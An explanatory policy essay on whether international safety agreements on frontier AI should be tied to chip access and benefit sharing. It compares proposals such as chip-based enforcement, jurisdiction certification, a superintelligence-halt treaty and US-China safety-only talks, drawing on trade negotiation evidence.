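# Should AI safety agreements be bundled with compute access and benefit sharing?

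## What would be tied to what

Governments that want international limits on the most capable AI systems can negotiate those limits separately or as part of a larger deal that gives states something they want from AI: chips, data centres, the use of advanced models, or money. Supporters expect the larger deal to draw in states that would otherwise stay away, while critics expect the extra subjects to delay or prevent agreement on safety. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means negotiating two or more subjects so that agreement on one depends on agreement on another.

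Companies in Singapore, for example, want compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, and they depend on American designs for the most advanced chips. Since 19 November 2026, the US has required licences to export such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except to buyers headquartered in the United States. The US government says it is worried that chips sold to these countries end up serving China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, replied that her government would work to keep "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, as Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

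Suppose the US government offered to let companies in Singapore import the chips without licences if Singapore adopted and enforced safety rules for the most capable AI systems. This offer is hypothetical, but the United States already uses chip access as a diplomatic reward for things other than AI safety. In July 2026 it gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there licence-free access to advanced AI chips. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) lists the official reasons as Emirati help against Iran, trade, and more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States.

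### What a state would promise

A frontier safety commitment is a state's promise to regulate the most capable AI systems. In the mildest versions, a government could require developers to test new models for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons, and to report the results, along with large training runs and serious accidents. It could also set security standards for model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. It could set capability thresholds, so that developers face stricter duties once a test finds a given ability. The strictest commitment is to halt the training or release of one system, or of every system above some limit.

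Few AI safety commitments bind states today. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reports that many initiatives rest on voluntary commitments or broad principles. Some leading companies have also voluntarily adopted their own thresholds.

Halts also raise the question of when they end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses the conditions for relaxing limits, and suggests that a state's incentives when it joins may depend heavily on the gap between the leader in AI and the next closest state. A strict regime can also be spread across several documents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a full draft treaty, but its commentary says that separate agreements are expected to cover different parts of it. It cites the precedent of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which left the details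 of inspections to later agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A deal is therefore linked if one part depends on another, whether the parts are in one treaty or several.

The same promise burdens some states more than others. Developer states are those whose companies train frontier AI, chiefly the United States and China. Adopter states mainly use AI developed elsewhere, and Singapore is closer to this group. A halt would stop projects already under way in a developer state. In Singapore, it would mostly rule out future options, while reporting and security rules would fall on data centre operators.

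### What a state would receive

The other half of the deal is benefit sharing, which means efforts to widen international access to AI's gains. The standard classification comes from *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It distinguishes three things that a state or company could share. They differ in how easily the provider can take them back, which matters when sharing is conditional.

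| What the provider shares | Forms it could take | If the recipient breaks a condition |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | Chips, subsidised cloud capacity, a common pool of compute, data, technical training, details of training methods | The provider can end cloud access quickly but cannot easily recover chips or knowledge |
| Access to AI systems | Online use of models, lower prices in poorer countries, export loans, models that anyone can download | The provider can close an online account but cannot recall a downloaded model |
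| Financial proceeds | A share of company profits, aid paid from taxes on AI, a global fund | The provider can stop later payments but not recover earlier ones |

Singapore's chips belong in the first row. Compute access here means permission or help to buy AI chips, host data centres or rent cloud capacity. This is an awkward reward for good conduct on safety because the chips can also train the systems that the safety rules restrict. Dennis and colleagues therefore also discuss conditions on use, such as audits or checks by cloud companies that customers are not training high-risk models on shared machines. Such conditions limit what Singapore does with the chips, but the invented offer goes further by making the chips depend on Singapore's laws for AI in general.

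Whether such a condition makes sense depends on the reason for sharing. Dennis and colleagues identify three motives: economic growth in poorer countries, technological self-determination (a country's ability to build, adopt and regulate technology as it chooses), and geopolitics.

The geopolitical motive for sharing AI benefits fits safety conditions best. It covers using those benefits to get states to adopt safety standards, to calm a race between rivals, to strengthen common defences and to win partners. Only some of these aims concern safety, however. The Emirati chips were used to win a partner, and a government that has used its leverage to get help against Iran has less left for securing testing rules.

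The goal of economic growth is only loosely compatible with safety conditions. A donor who wants to raise incomes can accept light conditions, but cutting off a government that breaks them hurts the people the money was meant to help. Often there is also no safety reason for a condition. About a third of the world's population lacks reliable internet access, and laying cables to connect them or providing a narrow tool for crop disease does not bring a country closer to training a dangerous model. Dennis and colleagues would start projects like these immediately.

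Bundling conflicts directly with self-determination, because outside monitoring of chips, or a ban on building rival models, takes away the independence that the sharing was supposed to create. Dennis and colleagues also describe a coercive sequence in which a powerful state restricts a technology that the market would have spread anyway, then offers to ease the restriction in return for concessions. The invented offer to Singapore would follow that sequence closely, since the licence requirement would be only weeks old. Officials in Singapore could reasonably doubt that the offer was a benefit if it only restored what they had in October.

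The motives for sharing reflect two different ideas of what sharing is, and *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) mentions both. One is that fairness requires everyone to have some of the gains from AI, because everyone bears some of the risk. The other is that sharing is a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which, roughly, users of genetic resources pay the countries that supply them. Someone who thinks Singapore is owed access will see a safety condition as an insult, but in a deal the condition is what Singapore gives in return for access.

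States may also want more than benefits in return for joining a safety agreement. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes benefit sharing from power sharing, which changes the balance of power between giver and receiver, for instance by giving the receiver a say in how the most advanced models are used. A state that gives up its own frontier programme might insist on power sharing, while Singapore, which has much less to give up, might accept chips.

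### How tightly the two halves could be joined

Between no connection and a single all-or-nothing text there are several intermediate arrangements, and the Singapore offer looks different under each.

The loosest arrangement is separate talks. Singapore discusses chip licences with the US government and safety with any interested party, and neither result affects the other. This is roughly how things stood in November 2026. In the same round of interviews where she discussed chips, Teo cited a call by Singapore, Norway and Finland for practical steps on matters such as reporting safety incidents.

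The next option is parallel talks, in which governments use separate negotiators and texts for the two subjects but time the talks together, perhaps around one summit, so that goodwill in one set of talks can help the other. Either set can still conclude without the other. The United States and China came close to this in September 2026, when their presidents agreed to set up an AI safety channel while trade and military talks continued, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

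A third arrangement is a safety treaty with a promise to share benefits. Singapore accepts the safety rules now, and developer states promise in the treaty to widen access to compute later. Singapore remains bound by the rules even if the chips never arrive. Governments have reason to discount such promises. Dennis and colleagues point out that in 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the United Nations foreign aid target of 0.7% of national income.

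Conditional access makes the benefit depend on continued compliance. Singapore's companies can import chips without licences only as long as Singapore meets its commitments. This requires someone to check compliance and a benefit that the provider can withdraw. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests small, reversible steps on both sides, so that neither has much to lose if the other cheats. Singapore's commitments can also be conditional, leaving it free to suspend its rules if the chips stop coming.

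The tightest form is the package deal, a linked agreement that each state must accept or reject as a whole. It would combine safety rules, chip licences, model access and a development fund, so Singapore, for example, could not accept the chips without the rules. Trade negotiators have a demanding version called the single undertaking, under which every member accepts the whole result. The World Trade Organization (WTO) summarises the principle in *The Doha Round in brief* as "Nothing is agreed until everything is agreed". Under this principle, a dispute between Brazil and the United States over the size of the fund would also delay Singapore's incident reporting.

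This ordering does not account for the difference between getting states to sign and getting them to comply. Vaaßen's review of the economics of linkage reports that the economist Giovanni Maggi distinguishes three types. In negotiation linkage, states settle two issues in one bargain. In enforcement linkage, a breach on one issue brings a penalty on the other. In participation linkage, a state that stays out of one agreement is penalised on another issue. A package deal guarantees only negotiation linkage. Unless the deal also provides for penalties, Singapore could sign it, collect its chips and then neglect the safety rules. Conditional access gives states less reason to sign than a package deal does, but more reason to comply afterwards.

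### Who can block a deal, and who can wait it out

The risk of bundling depends on the voting rule. The WTO makes decisions by consensus, which its founding treaty defines as the absence of a formal objection from any member present (South Centre, *Analytical Note on Implementation of Consensus in MC14 Preparations*, 2026). Silent or absent members therefore don't block a decision, but any one of the 166 members can block it by objecting at the meeting. In February 2025, South Africa, Türkiye and a few others blocked a request by 66 members to add an agreement on electronic commerce to the WTO's rules (Van den Bossche, *In search of consensus on WTO consensus decision-making*). Under this rule, a state that dislikes only the chip chapter of an AI package can also hold up the safety chapter.

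Governments can avoid the veto by making a plurilateral agreement without the objectors. Such an agreement binds only some members of an organisation and usually stays open for others to join. To work, it needs a critical mass, meaning that its participants account for enough of the activity in question that the absence of the rest does not matter.

Leaving states out has its own drawback, which depends on the kind of benefit. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, sort goods by whether people can be excluded from them and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A stable climate, unlike an oil reserve, is a public good because no state can be excluded from it, even one that did nothing to protect it, and one state's benefit leaves no less for others. A lower risk of AI catastrophe is also a public good. If the United States and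 China restrain their most dangerous projects, Singapore is safer whether or not it signs anything. It can free-ride, benefiting from others' commitments without making its own, and if enough states reason this way, the world gets less safety than they would all like.

A chip licence is an excludable benefit, meaning that members of an agreement can withhold it from other states. Bundling ties it to safety, which a state would get whether or not it joined, and the theoretical case for bundling rests on this difference. The argument is weaker if a few states gain enough from safety to provide it on their own. Blomquist and colleagues call such states a "privileged group", a term from the economist Mancur Olson, and raise the possibility that great powers might act as one. Nobody would then need to offer Singapore benefits in return for signing, though Blomquist and colleagues add that powers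 acting without coordination may also contribute to a race.

### Why the evidence comes mostly from trade

Bargains that exchange compute for frontier safety rules have almost no track record, so the evidence here comes from trade. Over several decades, many of the same governments have negotiated over farm tariffs, industrial goods, services and patents, sometimes in one package and sometimes separately, which lets researchers compare the results. Davis (2004), in *International Institutions and Issue Linkage*, made this comparison statistically for US farm negotiations with Japan and the European Union. She argues that linkage helps to overcome domestic opposition because it raises the stakes of the talks. In Singapore, the equivalent would be data-centre companies lobbying for safety rules they would otherwise ignore, because their supply of chips depended on those rules.

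The comparison is imperfect because nearly every state can offer market access in a trade negotiation, whereas very few host companies that train frontier AI. A safety agreement might therefore need only a handful of signatures to reach critical mass, but it could lose most of its value if one developer state refused to sign, no matter how many adopter states had joined for the chips.

Trade and safety agreements also differ in what outsiders lose. Governments can limit a trade agreement's tariff cuts to members, and exporters in the countries left out will complain to their own ministers. A safety agreement that averts a catastrophe also protects the states that stay out, so they lose no benefit by staying out unless the members have attached something else they want.

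## The case for tying safety commitments to access

An adopter state that joined a safety agreement would have to pass a law, hire people to test models and inspect data centres, and perhaps turn away foreign customers who want to rent computing power without answering questions. It would be doing this to reduce a risk that developer states mostly create, when it could benefit from other states' efforts without joining. Supporters of a combined deal doubt that many adopter states would sign on those terms. They propose offering these states access to AI in return for joining, and withdrawing it from any that break the rules.

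In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, written for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) makes the political argument most bluntly. He calls for a binding treaty that covers only a few extreme risks, such as loss of control over the most advanced systems, and leaves everything else to national governments. He argues that even this narrow treaty will not win broad support unless access is part of the same deal. Most governments, he says, are still asking how to get the technology, and they would see a list of restrictions as the countries that have it "pulling up the ladder behind them". He cites a 2024 United Nations report that found 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had joined none of the major international AI governance initiatives. This is weak evidence that those countries want something in return for joining, because some of the initiatives, such as the G7's,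 were never open to them.

These governments could do harm if they were left out. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) worries that one of them might become a "compute haven" that attracts AI developers by not regulating them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at every cognitive task. It warns that if even a few leading researchers moved to a state outside the agreement, AI projects there would benefit greatly. Companies that lost business to less careful rivals abroad would also lobby their own governments against joining.

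Access has an advantage over a single payment because a state needs it again every year. Belfield points out that the best chips go out of date within years or even months. A country that stockpiled chips and then dropped its safety rules would soon fall behind.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties had failed to produce their intended effects and that those with a trade component did much better. This also gives some support for tying safety to trade, although governments may simply put trade provisions into the treaties they already care about.

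### Certificates and market access

In August 2023, Trager and colleagues published one of the first detailed schemes, in which an International AI Organization would certify whole jurisdictions. To earn a certificate, a state would have to license frontier models, the companies that train them, and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, licensing models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) and data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. Data centre operators could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for the chips they bought. The state's own regulator would inspect the companies, while the international organisation would check that the state had adopted the rules and could enforce them.

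In return, the state would keep access to members' markets. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could refuse to sell those jurisdictions chips. Suppose Singapore lost its certificate. A Singaporean company whose accounting software runs on a model trained there could no longer sell it in member countries, and might be unable to buy more chips from them.

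Civil aviation already works roughly this way. A UN agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results, which national regulators act on. The US regulator can bar a country's airlines from operating in the United States if it finds that the country's government falls short of the agency's standards.

Such penalties have their own free-rider problem, since each member would prefer that another bear the cost of cutting off a trading partner. Trager and colleagues therefore suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification. A member that kept buying from an uncertified state would risk its own certificate, so governments that wanted leniency would have to organise to get it. Trager and colleagues concede that a club this strict would be harder to start, and that if one big market left, others might abandon the strict rule.

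The scheme threatens adopter states more than it rewards them. A certificate mostly protects trade that a state already has, and the import ban would hardly affect a country that exports few products containing AI. Chips would be a better reward, but Trager and colleagues expect that states would need certification to buy them and that it probably wouldn't be enough, because exporters have other reasons to refuse. The scheme does offer poorer states some practical help. The organisation would monitor companies for governments that cannot afford their own regulator, and it or a separate body would share safe AI technology.

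Trager and colleagues wanted governments to launch the plan at a global summit and settle the organisation's structure within six months. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and South Korea hosted another in 2024. The summits led to declarations, an international scientific report and a network of national AI safety institutes, but governments did not create a certifying body. The proposal is now discussed mainly in research, where Belfield treats it as the closest alternative to his own.

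### Paying states for the burden

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) offers more in return for safety commitments. O'Keefe, a lawyer who once worked at OpenAI, proposes that members commit to regulating their own frontier AI against catastrophic risks, sharing AI's benefits, and keeping high-risk systems out of the hands of non-members. He explicitly presents the sharing as compensation for the other two commitments.

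The states that stand to profit most from AI would have to contribute. Recipients, especially in the Global South, would choose from options including subsidised use of existing models, help adapting them to local needs, computing capacity to run them, and cash. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help design the package from the start, partly because it may have to compete with Chinese technological aid that carries fewer conditions. The rules would be light for most countries, since the agreement would not cover models without dangerous capabilities.

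Experts from a central organisation would inspect each member's regulation, and members would also review one another. The most powerful members would add their own intelligence and diplomatic pressure. A state that failed to comply would risk being expelled and losing access to frontier chips and software.

O'Keefe sees the weak point himself. A state could collect chips and model weights, leave the agreement and keep them.

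*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a 2024 essay that builds on O'Keefe's plan, lists ways the US government could keep control of the benefits it shares. It could offer models one to three generations behind the best, or narrow ones for uses such as healthcare. It could monitor how recipients use a model, filter the answers or slow the system down. It could also lend chips for running existing models while forbidding the training of new ones. In exchange, according to the essay, an ally might take steps at home to stop the spread of AI systems built as weapons.

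An international institution, or the parties themselves, would check that both sides kept their word. If the ally broke the deal, the US government could cut off its online access. The two sides could also place something valuable in escrow with a neutral third party, and whichever side cheated would lose it. According to the essay, rewarding states for slowing down their AI programmes may lead some to speed them up first so that they have more to trade. This risk applies mainly to countries that could plausibly build frontier AI, so it is a smaller worry with most adopter states.

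Both of these 2024 proposals have influenced research more than diplomacy. In their 2025 classification of benefits, Dennis and colleagues thank O'Keefe for his help, along with Sumaya Nur Adan and Joanna Wiaterek, who then led the development of a framework that starts from the recipients' position.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published in December 2025 by the AI Governance Initiative at Oxford, begins with the billions of people, many of them in poorer countries, whom AI's current path may exclude. It combines redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It defines benefit sharing as fair access "under conditions of safety", so giving a government a dangerous model would not count, whatever agreements that government had signed. The framework also sets out what recipients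 need to have in place to be ready for benefit sharing.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* listed benefit-sharing mechanisms for governments to put into operation at the India AI Impact Summit. Negotiators would still have to turn these mechanisms into a bargain enforced by inspectors and penalties.

### Withholding the chips

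Belfield relies on chips more heavily than anyone else. Under his September 2024 plan, an International AI Agency would set safety standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI. To enforce these standards, members of a Secure Chips Agreement would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied. He takes the idea from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits exports of nuclear material in a similar way.

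An importing state would have to regulate frontier training at home and keep track of its chips. If it stopped complying, it could not buy more chips until it complied again. The restriction would affect very few products, since Belfield and his co-authors estimated in earlier work that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

The checks would grow in stages. Each advanced chip would first get a unique identity, and sellers would report every transfer to a registry, which could begin with only six companies reporting. Auditors would later pick chips at random and trace them through their successive owners. After that, manufacturers could build checks into the hardware. One check sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply, which takes slightly longer to arrive if smugglers have moved the chip from Europe to China. Members would withhold chips from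 states that stayed outside the agency only in the last stage.

Belfield expects his agreement to cause resentment because, like the nuclear treaty, it would divide the world into states that are allowed a dangerous capability and states that are not. He names the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as big chip importers that might object to limits. The agreement would also encourage smuggling and could add to tension with China. He replies that American export controls already exist and will probably last, so an agreement would at least give excluded states a way to regain access.

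The problem with this reply is that the US government can grant access for other reasons, as it did for the Emirates in July 2026. Using chips as leverage has support well beyond the people who want to do it for safety. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, recommended it for deals with "geopolitical swing states".

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Belfield's plan, the Secure Chips Agreement, when it discusses the political settings in which chip-based checks might be useful.

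### Inducements to join a halt

The most demanding of these schemes is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that MIRI researchers published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and restricts research that leads towards superintelligence.

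The restrictions would affect adopter states too. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A university in Singapore with three servers of eight H100s each would have to move them or accept inspectors.

In exchange, states that joined would get security benefits and the use of AI infrastructure for permitted purposes. MIRI's later essay on countries outside the agreement proposes giving them time on the coalition's supervised computing clusters for socially useful work. Poorer countries would also get technical help, and richer members would pay a share of the costs. The founding members would pay for monitoring in the early years, when it costs the most. This is meant to make joining cheaper for small countries, but it also gives them a reason to delay joining.

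Inspectors would have physical access to chips at first, and could carry out challenge inspections within 24 hours if credible concerns arose. The United States and China would also gather their own intelligence. Any state, member or not, that moved towards superintelligence would face sanctions, then cyberattacks, and finally the seizure or disabling of its hardware. Before leaving, a member would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. States that never joined would lose access to chips, and members would ban imports of their AI services.

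Penalties like these make offers of access less necessary. A small country facing sanctions from both the United States and China would probably sign even if it were offered much less than time on a computing cluster. Inducements matter more for countries that already own many advanced chips, whose membership MIRI considers vital. MIRI would offer them trade and technology before resorting to pressure. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that the political will for the draft is missing, and they suggest starting with transparency measures and building up from there.

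### Promises without conditions

Two draft treaties from 2023 mention shared benefits but do not tie them to compliance. One of them, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), would ban AI systems above a limit that starts at 10²⁴ FLOP. Article VII covers benefits in one sentence, in which each state promises to work in good faith on measures to distribute them globally.

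That article does not oblige anyone to provide a particular sum or number of chips. Because the benefits are supposed to reach the whole world, a state would keep its share if it broke the cap and could expect one even if it never signed. The article may express a sincere intention, but it gives an adopter government no extra reason to join.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (October 2023) that a single international facility should have the sole right to develop the most advanced AI. Its benefits would go to signatories, which gives states a reason to sign. But Hausenloy and colleagues leave for later how to distribute them, and they expect the first benefits to be scientific breakthroughs, for example in medicine. Governments would give up the right to train advanced systems now in return for discoveries that nobody has made yet. The penalty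 is much more definite, since members would deny AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules.

Neither text has become a treaty. The compute cap has lasted better than the promise of benefits. MIRI's 2025 draft starts from the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and adds the inducements that Miotti's version lacked.

Stauffacher's proposal has a related problem, because some of the access it offers could not be withdrawn. He insists that access must be "real, funded, and early" because many governments in the Global South believe that the nuclear treaty's promise of peaceful technology fell short. His main channels are help with adapting open models, regional computing centres shared by several countries, and public funding for open models such as Switzerland's Apertus. A government that stopped enforcing safety rules would still have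 Apertus or any other model it had downloaded. The regional centres would be the easiest of the three channels to close to a state that broke its commitments. Open models might still persuade governments that the bargain is fair and lead them to sign, but they cannot keep those governments compliant afterwards.

### What would have to be true

Threatening to withdraw chips works only if frontier AI continues to need many of them. Belfield says his plan would be much less attractive if adding computing power stopped improving models, or if developers found ways to train them with far less of it. The second change is already happening gradually. The MIRI draft relies on an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today would need about 4 × 10²² in three years, and a treaty that never lowered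 its limits would no longer cover it.

The chips must also come from a few suppliers who act together. O'Keefe estimated in 2024 that the United States and its democratic allies held more than 90 percent of the supply chain's total value. Belfield notes that many steps in the chain depend on one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under comparable export controls has between six and 59 manufacturers. A state that loses access must have nowhere else to buy chips, so China's efforts to build its own chip industry threaten any version of the deal that leaves China out.

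Someone has to verify whether a state is keeping its promises, and O'Keefe admits that nobody yet knows whether this is possible at an acceptable cost. According to Belfield, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a similar task, didn't get its model agreement on inspections until about thirteen years after its founding.

The governments that control access to chips must care enough about safety to make access depend on it. They would have to refuse chips to a paying customer or an ally that broke the rules, and deliver them to a country that kept the rules but had little else to offer.

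Finally, adopter governments must want the access more than they dislike the rules, and be unable to get something nearly as good elsewhere. Stauffacher gives a reason to doubt this, at least for chips. He thinks adapting open models to local languages, farming and healthcare provides most of AI's value for development at a fraction of the cost of training new ones. If he is right, a government that mainly wants AI for its clinics and schools has little need for the newest chips and would not worry much about losing them.

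## The case for negotiating safety on its own

Two camps that agree on little else oppose bundling. Safety-first critics think that including chips and money would slow down or distort an agreement that the world needs soon. Several also want the United States to keep or tighten its chip restrictions. Development-first critics think that poorer countries need AI whatever happens in the safety talks, and that safety conditions would give the most powerful states another way to decide who gets it.

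### Two governments and little time

The case for negotiating safety on its own starts from how few countries develop advanced AI. An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover most of the danger, and only two governments could object to it. MIRI's researchers built *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* around this fact. They want every country to join eventually, but its governing council would start with only those two, because rules are easier to change when fewer governments have to agree.

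There may be little time to negotiate. Before Trump and Xi met in May 2026, McGuire estimated in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China was only eight months behind the United States. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, expected Chinese models to catch up soon with the American ones that had found software flaws experts had missed for decades. If a safety agreement has to wait for a settlement on chips, the models it was meant to govern could already exist by the time it is signed.

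Chips are also one of the hardest subjects to settle. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, thought farm trade was fairly easy to advance by comparison. Including chips in safety talks also brings in people who would otherwise leave the talks alone. Some members of Congress want tough new limits on what China can buy and on who can use American technology in other countries' data centres. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that these China hawks can still support cooperation on AI risks, but they would presumably fight a deal that loosened the limits.

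### How safety becomes a hostage

Bundling safety with other issues can lead a government to refuse a safety measure it would otherwise accept, in order to get something else. Suppose China would willingly report serious AI accidents to the United States because it wants to hear about American ones. If the US government hints that it might offer chips in exchange, Chinese negotiators have a reason to withhold reports they would have shared without the chips. The US government could likewise refuse to share its own reports until China bought more soybeans. Negotiating more subjects together gives governments more to hold out for, as negotiators found in the Doha trade round.

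Writers who favor negotiating safety on its own point to the AI talks that the US and China held in Geneva in May 2024. The US sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls. McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at the National Security Council under President Biden, concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to get technology.

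*The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's rise. A Chinese official who believed this would think it fair to raise export controls in Geneva. Thorbecke still wants both governments to insulate the safety talks from their economic competition, and she rules out a package deal.

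After Geneva, official talks on AI safety stopped for two years. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to resume them in May 2026, at a meeting where they did not discuss chip controls, according to MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026). In September they agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and in November they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US government tightened its chip restrictions the same week as the November agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

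The United States and China can agree on some safety measures while they disagree about chips. But these measures were easy to accept, since neither government had to stop training any models, and McGuire doubts that China would accept limits that kept it from catching up. The two subjects weren't fully separate either, since officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

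China may also have left chips aside in May because it wanted them less. MLex partly attributes their absence to China's drive to make its own, and Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips they can buy under licence. If that is right, chips are easier to leave out of a safety deal, but the US government would also gain less from China by including them.

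A linked commitment can also lapse when the other part of the deal changes. China does more to restrain North Korea's nuclear programme when the US government credibly reassures it about Taiwan, and tends to shield North Korea when it thinks American policy on Taiwan is shifting, according to *A Plum for a Peach?* (2026). American policy on access to AI changes often. The US government approved limited sales of H200 chips to China in January 2026, restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models in June, soon lifted the restriction on one, and tightened its chip controls in November. If China had promised to test its models in return for access, each change would have given it a reason to reconsider the promise.

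Singer would reject any trade of "chips for safety", but Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, says Washington should consider loosening export controls in exchange for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Mallaby argues that the controls did not stop China from building powerful AI, so the United States should be willing to bargain over them.

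The answer depends largely on what the controls achieve. McGuire thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or even 24 months, and that nobody could verify a Chinese promise on safety. If he is right about both, the trade is bad. If Mallaby is right, the US government would be giving up much less.

McGuire's own plan still uses chips as leverage over safety, but through a threat rather than an offer. He would keep chips off the agenda of the safety talks while tightening export controls, so that China, further behind and more worried, would have more reason to accept limits. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group, made a related objection to a policy memo from Anthropic, which also favours tighter controls. He expects that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and theft will make technical talks on safety harder.

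### Drezner on tactical linkage

Political scientists call it tactical issue linkage when a government links issues mainly to gain leverage, even if they have little to do with each other. *The Downside of Tactical Issue Linkage* (Drezner, 2026) criticises President Trump for treating arms for Taiwan this way. Taiwan had been waiting months for Trump to approve a $14 billion package of missiles, anti-drone equipment and air defences. After meeting Xi Jinping in May, Trump told Fox News that he was holding back the sale and called it "a very good negotiating chip". He did not say what he wanted for it, but he has pressed China to buy American aircraft, soybeans, beef and other goods.

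Drezner writes that most American administrations since the Second World War, though not Nixon's, preferred to negotiate each subject separately, under its own institutions and norms. He thinks this is right where those institutions and norms seem to work. He accepts that linking subjects can make sense for a country with a lot of leverage over another in many areas, as when Trump tied security guarantees for allies to economic concessions, but he objects to linking them without limit.

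Part of the harm fell on Taiwan, which was not a party to the bargain. Some of Trump's officials had assured Taiwan that American support was not negotiable, and the interview cast doubt on that. The arms are supposed to deter an invasion, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump Shouldn’t Give China a Veto on Taiwan Arms Sales* calls using them as a bargaining chip a strategic error. More generally, *Trump’s Taiwan Gamble* argues that commitments a government can reverse give it leverage in a negotiation but encourage opponents to test whether it would act in a crisis.

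The same could happen to a frontier safety commitment. If the US government offered to halt a dangerous training run in return for aircraft orders, other governments would wonder whether it would restart the run when the orders stopped. They could rely more on a halt that the US government wanted even without the orders.

Drezner's criticism applies less well to chips. Taiwan's air defences have nothing to do with soybeans, but chips train the systems that safety rules would cover. A government therefore has a reason besides leverage to discuss chips and safety together. His preference for separate bargains also assumes working institutions, and on AI the United States and China have only just agreed to set up a channel for incidents.

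### What safety-only proposals contain

MacCarthy and Schonander make the least demanding proposal, in which government experts from the US and China would regularly compare how they test models for dangerous abilities and how they reduce the risks, without negotiating anything. Each government would act for its own reasons, as in 2024, when Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and would not let the US government use the talks to press China to restrict its open models. Each side would get only information. That may be enough for governments that already want to be careful, but it gives a government that would rather race no reason to stop.

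Another option is for rivals to do safety research together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. The US government asked for nothing in return because the United States was also safer if Soviet weapons could not go off by accident. The early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

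AI is harder to divide up in this way. Bucknall and colleagues point out that some safety methods also make models perform better, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Even a safety-only project could therefore help a rival catch up, without anyone having bargained over that benefit. It could also expose sensitive information, for example about biological weapons, or give one side a chance to plant a hidden weakness in shared software. They think verification and shared protocols may be among the more suitable areas for joint research. Better verification would help a bundled agreement just as much as a separate one.

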